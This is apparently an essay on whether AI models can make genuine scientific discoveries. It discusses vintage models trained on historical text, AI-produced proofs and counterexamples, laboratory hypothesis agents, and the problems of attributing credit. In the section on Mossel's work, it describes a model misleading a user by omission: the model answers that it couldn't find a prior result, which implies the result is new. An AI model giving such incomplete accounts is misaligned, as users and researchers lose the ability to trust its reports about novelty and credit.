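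Recognising why an old theory fails is an important step, but Planck and Einstein also had to think of the quantum. The model also gets a good deal of help from its training, which includes only the few observations that turned out to matter, out of all the unexplained facts of the time, and presents them as contradictions. A physicist in 1900 had to decide whether a discrepancy came from new physics, a bad measurement or a mistake in the algebra.

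In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call models trained only on historical text "vintage". Their own vintage model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases from before 1931.

Talkie's forecasts are unimpressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it predicts that steamships will take ten days between London and New York in 2026. Fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in about half that time in 1930, so talkie is probably repeating older books. It also predicts that a second world war is unlikely, on the grounds that the madness of the first has passed, though its output mentions tension between China and Japan.

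The developers also gave talkie short descriptions of almost 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the text was under the model. Improbability rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This measures where the model's knowledge ends, but it doesn't show whether talkie could have worked out any of the later discoveries from earlier ones.

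Its attempts at programming are more relevant to discovery. Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, but talkie can solve a few simple Python exercises after seeing example programs. In one exercise, it had to decode a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Talkie solved it by changing an addition to a subtraction in the encoding program. This is a modest achievement, since all its correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. But the solution required recognizing that decoding reverses encoding and expressing that in a language absent from its training data.

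### Later text, hints and size

Researchers can't use talkie for Hassabis's test, because books from before 1931 explain general relativity. They could ask it about later discoveries, such as nuclear fission in 1938, but they would have to be sure that its training data contained no later text. This is difficult because a library catalogue may have the wrong date for a book, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern preface or footnotes. The developers used a classifier to remove such text, but talkie's answers still reflected some knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations.

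Hla's models have a similar problem. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a stricter version trained without it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes the version that the physics models build on, and says that this version's physics texts run up to 1905. Planck introduced the quantum at the end of 1900. If one of these models proposed that hot objects give off energy in fixed amounts, Hla would first have to check whether its training texts included Planck's idea.

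Even if the original training data contains no modern text, a modern system used in later training can introduce modern ideas. To turn talkie into a chatbot, its developers trained it on old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, partly to avoid modern conversations. But they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, which they acknowledge introduces some modern habits. In a test of physics, a judge trained on relativity could reward small steps towards it, and those rewards, rather than the model's own reasoning, could lead the model to the theory.

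These problems make a success harder to believe. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may just have been too small. Qwen2.5, one of the models in the experiments on impossible languages, had processed about 450 times as much text as GPT-1905. GPT-1905 can also process only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words, which is too few for a long physics paper. It would probably fail at today's first-year physics even if the textbook were in its training data.

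Poor scans make the available text less useful. Talkie's developers found that training on automatic transcriptions of old pages gave only 30 per cent of the performance they got from human transcriptions, or 70 per cent after simple cleaning. They planned a model at the level of GPT-3 for the summer of 2026. They think they can eventually collect more than a trillion tokens, which they expect to be enough for a model like GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT. A collection that ended in 1911 would be smaller. Unless developers find ways for models to learn much more from each page, there may never be enough old text to run a clean version of Hassabis's test on a model as capable as Astra.

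## Research results produced with current models

The designer of a game or an invented world knows its rules and can check a model's answers against them, but open research questions have no known answers to check against. A research result may also be new and correct without explaining anything, or the idea behind it may have come from a person. The kind of result therefore matters in each case, as does who framed the problem, who had the idea and who checked the result.

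### Four kinds of result

- A prediction states what will happen or what something is like. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shape into which a protein folds.
- A proof shows that a statement follows from accepted assumptions.
- A found object has a property that someone was looking for, such as a counterexample to a general claim.
- A new account of why something happens also covers changed conditions, as Newton's account of orbits does.

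Only a new account is an explanation in the sense used here, although some proofs also explain. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². You can prove this by induction, since the next odd number is always 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Or you can picture a square of tiles, where each odd number adds an L-shaped border that makes the next larger square. This picture shows why the sum is a square. The same idea extends to cubes, where layers of 1, 7 and 19 blocks give running totals of 1, 8 and 27.

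Finding a proof usually involves guessing at intermediate steps that might turn out to be false. So a model that finds a hard proof has probably made and rejected many guesses, even if nobody learns from the proof why the theorem is true.

### A counterexample that people explained later

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials has the same non-zero Jacobian determinant everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches small regions. For example, the map that turns the point (x, y) into (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that turns (x, y) into (x − y², y) undoes it.

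A counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and showing that two different points map to the same point. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the construction was opaque at first, but was later reverse-engineered and explained in geometric terms that people could understand. That work produced a family of counterexamples in three dimensions. For every n ≥ 3, the family contains a map for which a typical output comes from n different inputs.

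The model therefore found a counterexample that answered a question mathematicians had posed decades earlier, and the explanation of how such counterexamples arise came later. We can't tell from the first counterexample alone whether the model had any such explanation when it found it.

### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. If u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force such as stirring, they are

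∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a fluid flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an unreleased model had found a flow that does not stay smooth. In this flow, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and within a finite time the fluid's speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite.

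You can choose almost any flow and use the equation to work out which force would produce it. But when the flow's speed grows without limit, the force usually stops being smooth. OpenAI describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, so that the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous but cancel almost exactly, leaving a smooth force.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows to produce one that breaks down. The flows' combined force wasn't smooth enough to meet the institute's conditions, and the AI system overcame that last obstacle.

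People also steered the search. OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and set their model to work on all the open ones. They gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They used another program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours.

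Even with this help, the agents had to find a construction that specialists had not found, which is hard to describe as matching a familiar answer. The vortex also begins to explain why the speed grows and how the force can stay smooth. But mathematicians have had trouble getting more than that from the 166-page manuscript. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the manuscript, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

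### Proofs that software checks before people understand them

Confidence in these results comes mostly from Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement expresses the problem mathematicians meant to solve.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code doesn't match the proof in its paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Anyone who reads the paper to learn why the certified proof works may therefore be studying a different argument.

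Three more major claims followed. In October, OpenAI said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, has consistent foundations. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread along the number line. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force. The table shows the status of these claims in late November 2026.

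| Claim | Written proof | Check in Lean | Is the formal statement the right one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | 166 pages, different from the code | Passed | Hansen thinks so |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 1,147 pages, not released | Passed, about 1 million lines | Five physicists say yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | A four-page note | Passed, 17 million lines | No outside confirmation reported |
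| Navier–Stokes without a force | 79 pages | One numerical certificate not released | No outside confirmation reported |

The Clay Institute's rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it awards a prize, so none of these results could have official recognition yet.

The Riemann proof shows most clearly who contributed what. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He isn't yet an expert in those steps, and warned that his summary of them might make no sense.

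If that account is right, the model proposed ideas that its human partner had not had and couldn't immediately follow. Whether those ideas amount to an explanation is still unknown. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like this one partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. The seventeen million lines of code may contain either of these, or they may be only a very long calculation.

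The Yang–Mills proof is less likely to contain a new idea about nature. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. The committee that approved the result said it did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

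### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a claimed answer to an algebra question that had been open since the 1940s.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 are about 2 per cent of the total, but the true share with errors could be much higher, because these are only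 the first errors found. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Across the whole release, about 42 per cent of the main results have one.

Most of these results are proofs or constructions, and the questions they answer vary widely in importance. Where the questions came from matters more to the critics' argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. If so, it was choosing what to investigate, which people often say machines can't do. OpenAI didn't reply when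 *Scientific American* asked, and it hasn't published the prompts.

The success rate is also unclear. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and a family may not correspond to one problem.

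A smaller test by the research organisation Epoch AI is easier to interpret, because it used a known list of problems and a fixed budget. In its FrontierMath Erdős run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems. OpenAI says that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof is significantly more capable than Astra, so the two results don't conflict. But companies announce the problems their models solved, and the run helps correct the impression this gives because it also counts the problems Astra failed to solve.

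### Hypotheses that need a laboratory

Mathematicians can check a proof with software such as Lean, without knowing how anyone found it. Biologists have no equivalent, and a plausible explanation of a cell's behavior may be wrong in ways that only an experiment reveals. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* warns that agents can rapidly produce analyses that look convincing, and that neither a fluent explanation nor a significant result on one dataset counts as verification.

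In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude could still have contributed something new, but if those findings contained the central idea, Claude's role would be closer to working out the details. A full record of what the researchers told Claude, and when, would show which happened.

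The division of labour between the system and people is clearer in an older case. Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) asked Robin, a system of language-model agents, to find treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Cells at the back of the eye normally clear away debris from the light-sensing cells. After searching the literature, Robin proposed that drugs which increase this clearing might help, and it suggested candidates, which people then tested on cells in a laboratory.

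One drug, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the clearing. Robin analysed the data and proposed a further experiment to see which genes had become more active. The results suggested that the drug might work through a pump that removes fats from cells. In a second round, Robin proposed ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It had a stronger effect than the first drug.

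People chose the disease and did the laboratory work, while Robin proposed the hypothesis and interpreted the results. Its main result is a prediction about a drug's effect on cells, which the laboratory work confirmed. The proposed mechanism goes beyond that prediction and is a conjecture about why the drug works. It implies, for example, that the drug should have less effect in cells without the pump. Robin's hypotheses combined ideas already in the literature, as most in medicine do. Experiments on cells also don't show whether the drug would help a patient.

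### Open questions in AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

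This design separates skills that most announcements treat as one. People framed the questions, the agents chose how to investigate them, and the people who knew each question best judged the outcome. The agents programmed well enough to complete the projects, so their weakness was in the research itself. This is consistent with the record of laboratory agents that collected evidence and then did not use it.

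Two papers are too few to give a failure rate. The judges had already answered the questions in their own way and might have been hard on an unfamiliar approach. The models also predate Astra, which did far better than its predecessors at working out unfamiliar games. Still, one might expect current models to do well on this kind of test, because machine learning experiments run entirely on computers and return results quickly. A model that can prove a famous theorem may still struggle when nobody has stated exactly what would count as success.

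### Physics and the retreat from theory

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI's contributions to physics have followed human history in reverse. People began by predicting from patterns, as Mayan astronomers did when they used calendars to forecast eclipses. They later found formulas that fitted the data, such as Kepler's laws, and then developed theories built on general principles, such as Newton's and Einstein's. Early AI systems for physics searched for explicit formulas. The best-known recent ones, such as AlphaFold and the weather forecaster GraphCast, predict extremely well without stating any law.

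One group of researchers sorts discoveries into three categories: new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They list AI systems under the first two and put a question mark under the third.

A language model has conjectured a new formula in particle physics. Gluons are the particles that hold quarks together, and physicists had generally assumed that one type of collision between them has zero probability of happening. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara and colleagues show that the corresponding quantity isn't zero under special conditions. The physicists had worked out the first few cases by hand, but the expressions quickly grew complicated. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the physicists checked the proof.

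The guess went beyond the known cases and could have been false, so the model did at least part of what Chomsky and his co-authors said such programs can't do. However, the formula follows from the accepted equations for gluons, so it isn't a new theory.

The trend that Shalyt and colleagues describe is weaker evidence of a limit than it may seem. They attribute it to human incentives, since accurate predictions are useful and bring quick rewards. For example, a company that pays for better weather forecasts will get better forecasts, even if its networks could have learned something else. They also see no fundamental barrier to creativity in machines. Physicists have produced only a handful of new frameworks in the past century, so it is not surprising that a few years of work with language models have produced none. Shalyt and colleagues also raise the possibility that physics has become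 harder, or that some subjects, perhaps including protein folding, have no simple law to find.

More specifically, they argue that current models lack scientific taste, as Raju also thinks. A model can generate any number of strange ideas, but experienced physicists seldom write down how they judge which ones are worth years of effort, so models have little to learn this judgment from. Like Felin and Holweg, they also worry that training favours whatever experts currently believe.

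Lean also would not help a model find new axioms, because it only checks what follows from fixed ones. Shalyt and colleagues propose a program that instead adopts temporary axioms, derives their consequences, and revises the axioms when a contradiction appears. They also suggest testing models in artificial worlds and on historical discoveries, as the Einstein Test would.

### Why it is hard to tell who discovered what

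Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at MIT, thinks claims that language models reason their way to new science don't yet meet Popper's standard, because outsiders have no way to refute them. His paper first appeared as *The Refutability Gap*. In its later version, Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, contrasts a model that works something out with one that repeats somebody's work without credit. He identifies four obstacles to telling them apart:

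1. Nobody outside the company can search the training data, so a "new" result may have been there all along, perhaps in another language or in different words.
2. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.
3. Reports usually leave out the full conversation, so readers can't see how much the people contributed.
4. Companies seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have done without the model.

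Mossel adds that a model can mislead its user without claiming anything false. If a user asks whether a result is known and the model answers that it couldn't find the result, the user may conclude that the result is new.

The training-data problem is least serious for famous problems. If a complete solution to Navier–Stokes had been on the web, specialists would almost certainly have known, but they could more easily have missed a key idea. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while working on related equations. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their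 use of its products helped to improve its models. It considers this unlikely and points out that the proofs differ a good deal.

Failures have mostly gone unreported. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. The October release included the number of problems attempted and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the failed attempts, which the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish.

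We rarely find out what people would have achieved without the model, but the Riemann hypothesis may be an exception. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If the proof is correct, a person could have solved the problem without AI at about the same time, and the model's contribution was to produce a proof sooner, possibly by a different method.

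Mossel proposes publishing the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model and the complete conversation. Few companies would agree to all of that, and the standard is in one way stricter than the one for mathematicians, who can't list everything they have read. His choice between reasoning and plagiarism is also too stark, because the Navier–Stokes agents could have taken their strategy from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and still have worked out the missing step themselves. As evidence that models mostly retrieve, he says their performance collapsed on the altered school problems, which overstates what the later reanalysis found.

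Outsiders can get around several of these obstacles without the company's confidential information. For First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, experts wrote ten research problems they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) includes its model's attempts at all ten, including the failures. The same method would work for explanations. Scientists with an unpublished experimental result could give several models only the puzzling observation behind it, record every exchange, and compare the models' hypotheses with the result.
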